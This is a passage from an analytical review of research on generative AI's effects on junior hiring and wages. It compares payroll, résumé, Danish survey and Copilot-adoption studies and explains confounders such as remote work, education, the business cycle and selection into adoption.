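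Lambert and Schindler used simulations to test whether noise in AI exposure scores could make a true AI effect look like an effect of remote work. Even when the AI score contained as much random noise as information, their method made this mistake in about 5 percent of cases. But the errors in exposure scores aren't only random. Some jobs where nearly everyone uses AI get the same score as jobs where few people do.

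The remote-work explanation also has a timing problem. Home working became common in 2020, but Lambert and Schindler date the downward break in the junior share of hires to late 2022. They suggest that emergency arrangements took until then to become permanent. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming dates the start of the decline in the same chart to early 2022. These different readings are a reason for caution about arguments from timing.

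Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce Lambert and Schindler's result. Lambert and Schindler shared their remote-work scores, and adding these to the payroll regression reduces the gap for 22-to-25-year-olds from 17.9 to 15.2 points. An older classification of which jobs people can do from home reduces it only to 17.3. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. That leaves differences in the data. Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and define juniors by the level of the post, while the payroll team uses pay records and defines juniors by age.

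The payroll study's most persuasive test is limited to jobs that offer little scope for remote work. Some of these, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist, are highly exposed to AI. Across the whole group, employment of young workers still grew more slowly where exposure was higher. Remote work therefore can't fully explain the payroll findings, although it may well explain much of the pattern in the résumé data.

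Remote work and AI may not be competing explanations. Deming argues that the pandemic split junior jobs into pieces and made routine office work machine-readable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research finding that firms which took up remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If so, adjusting for remote work also removes some of the effect of AI.

### Degrees

Only the adjustment for education greatly reduces the payroll estimate. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues add the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from −0.18 to −0.09 and is significant only at the 10 percent level. In the panel of firms present since 2021, it shrinks from −0.19 to −0.06, a gap that could easily be due to chance. When the regression includes interest rates, remote work and education together, the two estimates are −0.08 and −0.05, and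 neither is significant.

An invented example shows how that can happen. These are changes in the number of young workers.

| | More exposed occupations | Less exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Many graduates | −15% | −6% |
| Few graduates | −5% | +4% |

Suppose 90 percent of young workers in exposed occupations are in the top row and 90 percent of those in less exposed occupations are in the bottom row. Employment then falls by 14 percent in exposed occupations and grows by 3 percent in the others, a gap of 17 points. Within each row the gap is only 9 points, so the other 8 reflect differences in workers' degrees rather than in exposure.

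How to interpret those 8 points depends on why graduate jobs did worse. The cause could be unrelated to AI. For instance, school closures may have left recent graduates with weaker skills. Education would then be a confounder, and 9 would be the better estimate. But AI could also be the cause. Language models are good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so a high share of graduates may indicate vulnerability to AI better than a score from 2023 does. In that case education is part of the channel through which AI works, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably treat the two figures as the ends of a range. The data give little indication of where in the range the truth lies, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates. Occupations with a high share of graduates therefore have no unexposed group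 to be compared with.

Some evidence counts against a purely educational cause. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, employment of young workers grew in those least exposed to AI and fell in those most exposed, and a similar gap appears among workers up to age 30. A general problem with graduates wouldn't produce that pattern. EIG's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* also finds that employment rates of young adults at every level of education have lagged behind those of other workers. Schooling doesn't easily explain this, but neither does AI, since young people without degrees mostly do less exposed work.

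Frank and colleagues used 3 million course syllabuses to test whether AI has devalued what universities teach. Graduates whose courses overlapped most with the tasks AI can do reached their first jobs slightly faster after ChatGPT's release, the opposite of what we would expect if AI had devalued their education. The difference is very small, with one standard deviation more of such coursework associated with a job search about 0.02 standard deviations shorter. Students also choose their own courses, so those who chose these subjects may have had better job prospects from the start.

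### Earlier downturns

A general slowdown in hiring would also hurt the young most. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) applies this argument to the current low-hire, low-fire market. Since April 2023, the employment rate of young adults has fallen relative to that of mid-career workers.

Meng and Chen tested how far an ordinary downturn could reproduce the pattern in exposed jobs. They looked at young people in the industries that score highest on AI exposure today, and at what happened to them after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI. Like Tucker, they used a triple difference, comparing people aged 22 to 24 with people aged 35 to 44. The figures are changes in log employment in the 21 states with data for all three periods.

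| | 2001 and after | 2008–09 and after | To the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Young, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Older, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Older, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Triple difference | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

In the recent period, young workers in exposed industries fell behind other young workers by 0.225 and older ones fell behind by 0.047, a difference of −0.178. This matches one of the payroll estimates above only by coincidence, since the two measure different things. The recent figure lies between the two earlier ones, and with standard errors of about 0.04, the three are statistically indistinguishable.

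So the third premise fails in its simple form, because young people in these industries have fallen behind their older colleagues by about the same amount before, with no language models involved. The bottom row of the table alone gives no reason to suspect a new technology.

The rest of the table, however, shows that employment of older workers in exposed industries fell in the two recessions but rose slightly this time, by an amount that chance could explain. Meng and Chen calculated the same triple difference for 30 three-year periods between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the 2008–09 recession, and nearly all the results were between −0.084 and +0.083. The recent figure is about twice as bad as the worst of those. Young people in exposed industries have therefore fared as they usually do in a recession, even though there was no recession and total employment was growing.

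One reading is that the office economy had its own slump, which national totals hid. The other is that AI is now affecting these entrants the way recessions used to. Another of Meng and Chen's tests gives the first reading some support. They reshuffled the exposure labels at random to see how often a gap this large would appear by chance. When they shuffled among all industries, it almost never did (p = 0.002). When they shuffled only within broad sectors, it appeared about one time in eight (p = 0.121). Much of the gap therefore lies between sectors, such as finance and construction, which also differ in many other ways. Meng and Chen don't choose between the two readings, and they say their data can't rule out an effect of interest rates. They also designed most of these comparisons after seeing their main results, which makes the p-values less reliable.

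The St. Louis Fed has published work on both sides. Its paper *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* breaks down the changes in young people's employment. In the bank's district, which covers all or part of seven states around Missouri, the paper attributes nearly half of the rise in young workers' unemployment to "AI job demand".

### Software developers

All of these explanations apply at once to software developers, who went through six changes in under three years. Developers use AI more than almost anyone, they are near the top of the remote-work ranking, most have degrees, and many work for companies that investors fund in the hope of later profits.

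| What changed | When | Why it would mean fewer young developers |
|---|---|---|
| Move to home working | From 2020 | Beginners are harder to train and supervise |
| End of the pandemic hiring boom | Early 2022 | Firms had more developers than they needed |
| Change to US research tax rules | Tax year 2022 | Developers' salaries cost more after tax |
| Rise in interest rates | From March 2022 | Projects that pay off late are dearer to finance |
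| GitHub Copilot | June 2022 | AI completes lines of code |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | AI writes code on request |

The tax change is the least familiar of these explanations. Until 2022, American companies could deduct all their research spending, including software developers' salaries, in the year they spent it. After that, they had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years. Take a small software company that earns $1 million and spends all of it on developers. Under the old rule, it had no taxable profit. If it can deduct only a fifth of the salaries in the first year, it has a taxable profit of $800,000 and owes $168,000 at the 21 percent federal rate, even though it has already spent the money. Frank and colleagues mention this as one possible cause but say they know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on jobs.

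Crane and Soto made the most careful attempt to separate a shock to coders from changes in the industries that employ them. Employment in coding occupations grew by about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT and 3.9 points more slowly after it. In the industries that employ the most coders, growth fell from about 6 percent a year to zero. Controlling for industry-wide changes reduces the overall slowdown from 3.9 to about 3 points, so a slump in the technology sector explains only a minority of the slowdown.

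That adjustment treats any fall in coders' share of an industry's staff as a shock to the occupation, because it assumes that weaker sales, tighter finance or a new tax would leave the share unchanged. The assumption is reasonable for weak sales, which should lead a software publisher to cut coders and sales staff alike. It is less reasonable for the research tax, which fell on developers' salaries but not on sales staff's, and for a hiring boom that left firms with too many developers in particular. The adjusted figure would include the effects of both, along with the effect of AI.

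Crane and Soto's chart is consistent with some over-hiring. The total number of coders is still fairly close to where the trend of 2016 to 2019 would have put it, so part of the slowdown may reflect growth that came early, during the pandemic. But the slowdown remains when they drop the pandemic period from the data, and also when they drop 2022 and 2023.

These developer-specific causes matter much less outside software. Excluding computer occupations hardly changes the payroll gap for young workers, and the gap remains large when technology firms are excluded, so neither the tax rules nor a technology bust can be its main source. These tests don't show how much either cause affected developers themselves.

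The timing of the job losses helps to separate, roughly, those caused by AI from those with other causes. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that in the payroll study's two leading examples, software development and customer service, almost half of the decline in young workers' employment had already happened by June 2023. OpenAI had only begun letting other companies build ChatGPT's model into their software that March, and it didn't sell a version with business-grade privacy until August. Firms can't have reorganised their engineering teams around the technology by June. The Stanford team largely accepts this, and attributes the early losses at least partly to other causes.

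The later losses are harder to explain without AI. They came as coding models were improving fastest, after the hiring boom had unwound and interest rates had stopped rising, though remote work and the tax rules could still have been holding recruitment down. Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk in computing occupations did rise in a handful of states after ChatGPT's release, and they accept that timing alone can't rule out AI there. Two of those states are California and Washington, where AI use among programmers is probably heaviest, but so was the pandemic hiring boom. Separating the two effects would require records of which employers use AI, so that software firms that adopted it could be compared with those that did not.

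## Comparing firms and workers that use AI with those that do not

Several research teams now match employment data to software licences, company card payments, job advertisements or surveys of chatbot use, so they no longer have to guess from job titles who uses AI. Comparing users with non-users is still difficult because firms and workers chose whether to use AI, and those that chose it early were already different from the rest.

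Two hypothetical companies each start 2021 with 100 staff and lose 10 people a year. The growing company hires heavily during the boom and less afterward, and it buys AI in January 2023. The steady company only replaces the people who leave and never buys AI. In this example, AI has no effect on hiring.

| | Growing company: hires | Growing company: staff at year end | Steady company: hires | Steady company: staff at year end |
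|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 40 | 130 | 10 | 100 |
| 2022 | 30 | 150 | 10 | 100 |
| 2023 | 20 | 160 | 10 | 100 |
| 2024 | 20 | 170 | 10 | 100 |

The growing company hired an average of 35 people a year before it bought AI and 20 a year afterward, while the steady company's hiring stayed at 10. A researcher using difference-in-differences would conclude that AI cut hiring by 43 percent. The growing company's average year-end headcount rose from 140 to 165, so the same method would also lead the researcher to conclude that AI raised employment by 18 percent. Both conclusions are wrong, because the company was already growing, and its growth was already slowing, before it bought AI.

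Firms that adopt AI may already have been hiring differently from those that do not, a problem economists call selection into adoption. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studies 5,414 large firms, some of which bought the business version of GitHub Copilot after its launch in January 2023. The eventual buyers had hired unusually fast in 2021 and slowed sharply in 2022. When Raymond and Dillon compared buyers with non-buyers before and after ChatGPT's release, technical hiring appeared to fall by 10.1 percent and technical headcount to rise by 6.7 percent. A researcher could therefore have concluded that AI reduces or increases programming jobs, depending on which measure they used.

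### Danish workers and their employers

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, have the fullest records of AI use by both workers and employers. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, they and Denmark's national statistics office sent survey invitations to 115,000 workers through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. They picked 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time: accountants, customer support staff, financial advisers, HR staff, IT support staff, journalists, lawyers, marketers, office clerks, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces completed the 2024 survey. They linked the responses to monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

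According to their workers, about 43 percent of employers encouraged chatbot use and only 6 percent banned it. Even when employers did not encourage chatbots, supply them or provide training, 41 percent of workers had used one at work and 7 percent used one daily. When employers did all three, 93 percent had used one and 28 percent used one daily, and 19 percent of workers reported saving more than an hour a day.

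Chatbot users earn more than similar people in the same occupation who don't use them. The premium is about 9 percent for users whose employer encourages chatbots and 4 percent for other users. The whole gap already existed before ChatGPT was released, so it does not appear to be a reward for using AI. Earlier research on computers raised a similar problem. In 1993 Alan Krueger found that people who used computers at work earned more, and John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke later found a similar premium for people who used pencils.

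After subtracting the earlier gap, Humlum and Vestergaard find that chatbot use has close to zero effect on earnings, hours and hourly wages, and they can rule out average effects larger than 2 percent in either direction. The result holds for daily users and for people who report saving over an hour a day. It also holds in each of the 11 occupations, though the confidence intervals for single occupations are wide. Among users, 97.7 percent said chatbots had not affected their pay.

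This is a precise null result, but the 2 percent limit depends on the assumption that an earlier trend would have continued. Users' earnings were already growing slightly faster than other people's before ChatGPT. The month-by-month estimates, which don't depend on that assumption, rule out only effects above 3 percent.

Most users (85 percent) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. AI also created new tasks for about 8 percent of users at workplaces that did not promote chatbots and about 17 percent at workplaces that did. Roughly a third of the new AI-related work consists of checking AI's output or checking that people use it properly. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot at work reported extra work because of AI, mostly from dealing with their students' use of it. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that employers have so far absorbed AI by rearranging work. They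 also acknowledge that people may overestimate the time they save.

Between November 2022 and December 2024, the time chatbot users worked in their latest occupation rose by about 4 percent of a full-time job more than it did for non-users, because more users had switched into that occupation. There was no such gap before ChatGPT. The switchers tended to move into better-paid occupations where chatbots are more useful, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes.

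I would not attribute the 12 points to AI, because most of the Danes in that comparison stayed in their old occupations, and people often change occupation for better pay. The direction of causation is also unclear. A chatbot might help someone get a job in IT support, or someone who has just started in IT support might find a chatbot especially useful.

The survey covered only people still working in one of the 11 occupations in mid-2024, so comparing users with non-users misses anyone AI had already pushed out of those occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard address this by tracking whole workplaces, including staff who later left. Since ChatGPT's release, total hours have grown by the same amount, to within 2 percent, in workplaces that encourage chatbot use as in those that do not. Hiring, departures and wage bills have not diverged either.

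The result for young workers is the most important because Denmark has seen a decline similar to the American one. Early-career workers' share of employment in the 11 occupations was about 8 percent and fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. It fell no faster at workplaces that encourage chatbots, and the estimates rule out an extra fall of more than a third of a point there. Because only 43 percent of workplaces encourage chatbots, an extra fall of that size could account for at most 0.14 of the 0.6 points (0.43 × 0.33). On this evidence, employers' adoption of chatbots explains less than a quarter of the Danish decline, and possibly none of it.

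However, daily chatbot use differs by only about 11 percentage points between the two kinds of workplace, from 18 percent of workers where the employer encourages use but does nothing more to 7 percent where it does nothing. If daily use cut the labour an employer needed from each user by a tenth, encouraging workplaces would need only about 1 percent fewer hours than the others, a difference the study could not distinguish from zero. The study's finding of no effect is therefore much less precise for chatbot use than for encouragement.

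### Firms that advertise for AI integrators

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, revised May 2026), Hosseini and Lichtinger reach the opposite conclusion about young workers in the United States. They use online résumés from 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms. Résumés rarely reveal whether a firm uses AI, so they also searched 199 million job advertisements for "GenAI integrators", their term for people whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. Keywords such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering" turned up 603,152 advertisements, and a language model classified 131,845 of them as real integrator jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger count a firm as an adopter if it posted at least one of these. The 10,433 adopters make up 3.7 percent of the firms but 16 percent of the employment.

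Between 2018 and 2022, junior employment followed nearly the same path at firms that adopted AI as at other firms. It began to drop at the adopters in early 2023 and was about 9 percent lower, relative to the other firms, six quarters later. Senior employment did not diverge in this way.

Hosseini and Lichtinger's main check is a triple difference, the method Tucker used on the Census records. They compare the change in junior jobs relative to senior jobs at adopters with the same change at other firms, so a bad year that hurt an adopter's junior and senior staff alike cancels out. They also control for anything that affected juniors throughout an industry. Their estimate is again about −9 percent.

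Something other than AI may still have hurt junior workers in particular at the kinds of firms that adopt it. A general cut in hiring would have this effect, since it reduces the number of junior workers first, and adopters had reason to cut. They averaged 546 employees, compared with 108 at non-adopters. About 61 percent of adopters were in information, finance or professional services, compared with 28 percent of non-adopters.

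Hosseini and Lichtinger have some good answers to this. When they line firms up by the date of their first advertisement for an AI integrator, junior employment is flat for the two years before it, starts falling about two quarters after it, and is 8 percent lower after two years. They also found that junior employment at adopters was not unusually sensitive to interest-rate surprises between 2015 and 2021. Adopters removed the tasks most exposed to AI from their junior job advertisements faster than other firms did, although that result is only marginally significant.

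The timing is harder to defend. The main comparison treats a firm as an adopter throughout, even if it posted its first integrator job in 2025. Only about 30 firms a month posted a first integrator job before 2023, compared with around 400 a month after the surge, so most adopters had not yet posted one when their junior employment began to fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped hiring for work they expected AI to do soon. That could be right, but then managers' expectations caused the decline, rather than the adoption the study measured.

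After ChatGPT's release, juniors in highly exposed occupations at firms that adopted AI lost about 7 percent relative to juniors in less exposed occupations. This looks like the end of a boom, because they had gained about twice that between 2018 and 2022. But senior staff in the same occupations kept gaining, and it isn't clear why a general slump would have spared them.

The drop came from hiring. Adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter than expected from the comparison, while 1.1 fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this an 80 percent fall in junior hiring, which can't be right for adopters. They divide by 5.06, the average number of junior hires across the whole sample, which is mostly much smaller firms. By their own averages, an adopter hires about 30 people a quarter, half of them juniors, so the fall is nearer 27 percent. That fits the employment figures much better,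 since a net loss of 2.9 juniors a quarter from roughly 225 comes to 8 percent over six quarters.

Chandar's doubt about inferring adoption from job advertisements applies here too. The method also misses firms that retrain their own staff or hire a contractor, and firms whose staff use AI without any plan by the firm. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this last case "silent" adoption, and they point out that counting such firms as non-adopters should make a true effect look smaller. The firms that the method does identify are unusual adopters, because they are reorganising their work around AI and are willing to create a post for it. Some of them are consultancies that install AI for other companies.

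### Card payments and software licences

Payments are a more direct sign of use. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) matched the AI spending of 21,559 American firms with their headcounts from January 2021 to February 2026. Kharazian and Stevens work for the payments company Ramp, whose records also supplied the evidence on freelance spending, and Simon works for Revelio Labs. A firm counts as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row.

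The third of adopters that spent the most per employee had 10.2 percent higher headcount over the next two years than firms that adopted later, and 12 percent higher entry-level headcount. The other two thirds showed no detectable change. Kharazian and colleagues accept that adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing before they adopted AI, so they compare early adopters with later ones.

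Their measure of heavy spending can also put firms in the heavy-spending group because they are hiring. It divides a firm's AI spending in its first three months by its headcount in the month before. Suppose two firms with 20 staff each pay $30 a month per person for AI. If one stays at 20, its measured spending is $30 per employee a month. If the other grows to 24, 27 and then 30 people, its measured spending is $40.50, because its larger bill is still divided by the original 20 staff. Comparing heavy spenders with firms that will become heavy spenders later doesn't fix this, since the later firms' own hiring spurts are still to come. An initial spurt alone wouldn't explain why the gains built up gradually over two years, but many fast-growing firms keep growing.

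*Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* (Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues, 2026) also finds that adopting Copilot is associated with a 3 to 5 percent higher monthly probability of hiring software engineers, with entry-level hires accounting for the increase. The data cover tens of thousands of companies over six years, according to *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, Probabl's interview with Carpanelli. The four researchers, from LinkedIn and GitHub, interpret the result as a sign that higher productivity and new tasks outweigh displacement.

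Raymond and Dillon found that firms that bought Copilot were already hiring more than other firms before it went on sale, so selection alone might produce an association of a few percent. The probability of hiring also doesn't measure how many people a firm hires. A firm that hires one engineer every month has a higher monthly probability of hiring than a firm that hires ten every other month, even though it hires fewer people.

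To avoid selection bias, Raymond and Dillon used the dates when firms were due to review their contracts with GitHub. All the firms already used GitHub's platform for storing and reviewing code. Buying a new tool at a big company requires agreement from lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers, and a contract review already brings them together, which makes it an easier time to add Copilot. GitHub had set the dates before Copilot's business version existed, so whether a firm's review fell in February or October had little to do with its hiring plans.

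A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than firms still waiting for a review, and their monthly technical hiring was 7.6 percent lower. Since the review led only about a fifth of firms to buy Copilot, the effect on those firms must have been several times larger than the average. Dividing 7.6 by 0.2 gives a fall of 38 percent. Raymond and Dillon's preferred estimate, which uses quarterly data, is a fall of 29 percent, from about 55 technical hires a quarter to 39.

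The fall was concentrated in junior jobs made up mostly of coding. Hiring of junior software engineers dropped by about 40 percent at the firms that the review prompted to buy, while hiring of experienced software engineers and of infrastructure engineers held steady. Firms became choosier about the experienced engineers they hired, who had about 1.3 more years of potential experience than before. Separations did not increase and total technical headcount did not change within the year.

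This is the best evidence so far that AI adoption itself reduces entry-level hiring. The reviews didn't affect technical hiring before Copilot went on sale or the hiring of accountants afterward, so they don't seem to coincide with general budget cuts. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but the finding doesn't make Copilot look good. The evidence is limited to old, large firms, with about 8,300 staff on average, and the estimate applies only to those that bought Copilot because the review made it easier. The study also confirms that much of the slowdown had other causes. Even at firms that never bought Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7 to 1.8 percent between January 2022 and December 2024, and Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the drop in technical hiring to conditions affecting the whole occupation.

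Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, offer an explanation for why AI would hurt junior coders and spare engineers who mix coding with design, based on how exposure is spread across a job's tasks. For example, two office jobs might each have ten equally long tasks. In one, AI does a fifth of the work in every task. In the other, it does two tasks completely and none of the other eight. Average exposure is 20 percent in both, but the person in the second job can move the freed time to the eight tasks that still need a human.

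Their data, from American résumés and job advertisements between 2010 and 2023, fit this account. When an occupation's average exposure at a firm was one standard deviation higher, its share of the firm's staff fell by about 14.5 percent over five years. When the exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks, the share rose by about 7.5 percent. To deal with selection, Hampole and colleagues used the universities from which each firm had traditionally recruited. If those universities began producing more AI graduates, adopting AI became cheaper for the firm, whatever its own prospects. Firms that adopted AI for this reason grew faster, which offset most of the losses in exposed occupations. The period is almost entirely before generative AI, whose effects may differ in size even if the mechanism is the same.

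### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, reports on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The survey found that 69 percent of firms use AI, but nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Over the next three years, executives expect AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent on average, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. American executives expect a larger cut of 1.2 percent, according to the Atlanta Fed (2026).

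*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed American survey, of 734 senior finance executives near the end of 2025. Weighted to match the economy, their answers imply that AI would reduce employment by just under 0.4 percent in 2026, or about 502,000 jobs, with a confidence interval from roughly 262,000 to 741,000. Firms with 500 or more staff expected cuts, while smaller firms expected to add a few people. Half of the executives said AI would replace no roles. The executives expected routine clerical workers' share of their staff to fall by more than 2 percentage points by 2028.

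The half-million is about three and a half times the number of cuts that employers publicly attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. The two figures needn't conflict, because the executives' forecast includes posts that firms leave empty, which don't appear in layoff announcements. The half-million is also only a forecast, and the survey collected it in wide bands. An executive could choose "little to no change" or a decrease of 1 to 5 percent, and Baslandze and colleagues count the latter as 3 percent.

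Those bands may also explain why so many executives report no effect while Raymond and Dillon find a large one. A firm with 8,000 employees that hires 16 fewer engineers a quarter ends the year with 64 fewer people than it otherwise would have, or 0.8 percent of its workforce, so its finance chief could accurately answer "little to no change".

### Why the Danish and American results disagree

The main studies of firms differ in what they count as adoption and in whom they compare adopters with.

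| Study | What counts as adoption | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Employer encourages chatbots | Danish workplaces that don't | No extra fall in early-career share |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Firm advertises for an AI integrator | All other American firms in the sample | Junior employment −9% |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Firm pays for AI three months running | Firms that adopt later | Entry-level headcount +12% at heavy spenders |
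| Raymond and Dillon | Firm buys Copilot, with the contract review as the prompt | Firms still awaiting their review | Technical hiring −29% |

A difference in timing can't explain why the Danish and résumé studies conflict. The Danish records run to December 2024, and by the middle of that year junior employment at American adopters had already fallen 9 percent relative to non-adopters. Both studies predate most of the coding agents that firms use now, so neither is a good guide to 2026.

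National institutions probably don't explain the disagreement either. Danish employers can hire and dismiss workers about as easily as American ones, and Danish workers took up chatbots about as quickly. Young people's employment has also fallen in several exposed Danish occupations, including software development and customer support. The disagreement is over whether it fell more where employers adopted AI. French firms that report intensive AI use, like the Danish adopters, show no significant difference in total employment from other firms.

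How a study measures adoption matters more. In *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, Babina (2026) argues that researchers can reach different conclusions because datasets on firms' AI capture different things, such as inventing it or using it, and building it in-house or buying it. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot costs an employer almost nothing and may change little, whereas creating a post to rebuild the firm's work around AI is a bigger commitment. If only the bigger commitment reduces hiring, both studies could be right. However, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect even at workplaces that combined encouragement with a company chatbot and training, although that still falls well short of a reorganisation.

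The comparison groups may also widen the gap between the two results, by making any Danish effect look smaller and the American one larger. In Denmark, firms' age, size, productivity and other recorded characteristics explain only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement within an occupation, so the two sets of workplaces are much alike and selection is a minor worry. But many people in the comparison workplaces use chatbots anyway, which hides part of any effect. The American adopters differ from their comparison group in size, industry and seniority, so some of the 9 percent estimate for them could come from the end of the technology boom.

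Raymond and Dillon's result suggests how the Danish and American findings might both be partly right. They found a sharp fall in hiring for junior coding jobs but no fall in total technical headcount. Software developers are just one of the 11 Danish occupations, and the Danish estimate for them alone is too imprecise to rule out a similar fall in junior hiring. The American résumé sample has many more technology firms among its adopters, so such a fall would affect its results more. This can't fully explain the difference, because Hosseini and Lichtinger find slower junior hiring at adopters across industries. No one has yet repeated the contract-review method for customer service, law or marketing.

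Employers may also have cut junior hiring because of what they expected AI to do, whether or not they had adopted it. Danish workplaces with and without AI would then have cut back together, and comparing them would not reveal the effect.

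## Wages and earnings

When an employer stops hiring junior staff, its average pay goes up even if nobody gets a pay rise. This would happen, for example, at a hypothetical software firm with 40 junior and 60 senior developers that let its junior staff shrink by half.

| | Juniors | Seniors | Total pay | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 at $70,000 | 60 at $130,000 | $10.6 million | $106,000 |
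| Half as many juniors | 20 at $70,000 | 60 at $130,000 | $9.2 million | $115,000 |
| Half as many juniors, on 10% less | 20 at $63,000 | 60 at $130,000 | $9.06 million | $113,250 |

In the second row, average pay has risen by 8.5 percent, although every developer still at the firm earns the same as before. In the third row, average pay has risen by 6.8 percent, even though pay for junior work has fallen by 10 percent. This composition effect makes average pay a poor guide to changes in pay for the same work wherever junior hiring has fallen.

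Scott Davis of the Dallas Fed reports in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* that average weekly pay in computer systems design, the contract-programming industry, has risen by 16.7 percent since the fall of 2022, against 7.5 percent nationally, while employment in the industry has fallen by 5 percent. Together, these figures imply that the industry's total wages grew by about 10.9 percent, close to the 10.2 percent for the whole economy. Workers may have had large raises, or average pay may have risen because the industry lost its lowest-paid staff.

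Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, found that exposure to AI predicts slightly higher wages. But exposed jobs were already well paid before ChatGPT, so their high pay isn't evidence that AI raised wages. To measure whether AI has changed what a job pays, researchers have to follow pay over time while holding the mix of workers steady.

### Base pay in the payroll records

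The ADP records include each worker's annual base salary, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for inflation. They find little difference in how salaries changed over time between age groups or between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Because hiring fewer junior workers could have raised average salaries, they also looked separately at people who stayed with one employer and at new hires.

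Among workers who stayed on, real base pay grew more slowly in jobs more exposed to AI, for both young and older workers. Among new hires, young people's starting pay was not clearly linked to exposure, while older people's rose modestly faster in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider all these differences small compared with an employment gap of roughly 20 points, and conclude that employers have mainly adjusted the number of young staff rather than base pay.

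Young software developers are a partial exception. Their base pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' after ChatGPT's release, though the difference has since narrowed. This pattern could arise if firms mainly stopped hiring lower-paid engineers, or if fewer young people looked for such jobs.

Changes in hiring standards may also not show up in starting pay. The Copilot study based on contract reviews found that firms became more selective about the experienced engineers they hired. If employers are now equally selective about beginners, an unchanged starting salary goes to a better candidate than it did in 2022, which amounts to a pay cut for a candidate of any given ability.

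The larger gap in the ADP records is that they cover salary but not bonuses, overtime, commissions, tips or company shares. These extras are largest in the highly paid jobs that are most exposed to AI. If a developer earns $150,000 in salary and $50,000 in bonuses and shares, an employer that halves the extras cuts total pay by 12.5 percent, but the ADP figures don't change.

### Lower pay in exposed jobs

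*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) reaches a very different conclusion using two other sources. It uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures on median hourly pay for each occupation in each industry from 2018 to 2025, and Revelio's collection of résumés and job advertisements up to June 2026. The paper covers only industries with many office jobs, such as information, finance and professional services.

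Their regressions compare occupations more and less exposed to AI within the same industry and year in the official data, and within the same firm and year in Revelio's. Both allow pay in occupations suited to remote work to change differently over time. The results below are the change in inflation-adjusted pay for an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure relative to one at the 10th.

| Measure of pay | Year | Change |
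|---|---|---|
| Median hourly pay, everyone in the occupation | 2025 | −4.9% |
| Pay in job advertisements | 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay, all levels | 2026 | −10.8% |
| Starting pay, junior posts | 2026 | −7.5% |
| Starting pay, mid-level posts | 2026 | −3.2% |
| Starting pay, senior posts | 2026 | −1.8% (not significant) |

There is no detectable change in employment in the official data. Starting pay in junior posts fell for workers of every age, with the largest estimated fall among those over 40. The fall in pay is therefore tied to the rank of the post, unlike the job losses in the payroll records, which are tied to workers' age.

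The December 2025 version, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages*, compared whole firms and reported that average pay fell 4.5 percent at exposed firms, while starting pay fell about 6 percent for both junior and mid-level posts. The new design is stronger because a firm's bad year can no longer be mistaken for an effect of AI. Pay trends in exposed and unexposed occupations also did not differ systematically before 2022, and adjusting for new workers' sex, race, education and experience barely changes the estimates.

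The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Azar and colleagues estimate an average fall of 4.6 percent since 2023 after weighting the official data to make exposed and unexposed occupations more alike. Another weighting method gives a fall of nearly 7 percent, and without these weights the fall is a little over 1 percent. The estimated fall was also smaller in 2025 than in 2024, when it was 6.7 percent, although AI use was spreading.

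Starting pay fell 10.8 percent overall, more than at any of the three levels. Part of the overall fall probably reflects a shift toward lower-ranking posts, although the separate estimates also use different sets of jobs. The figures for each level are a better guide to how pay has changed for a given kind of post.

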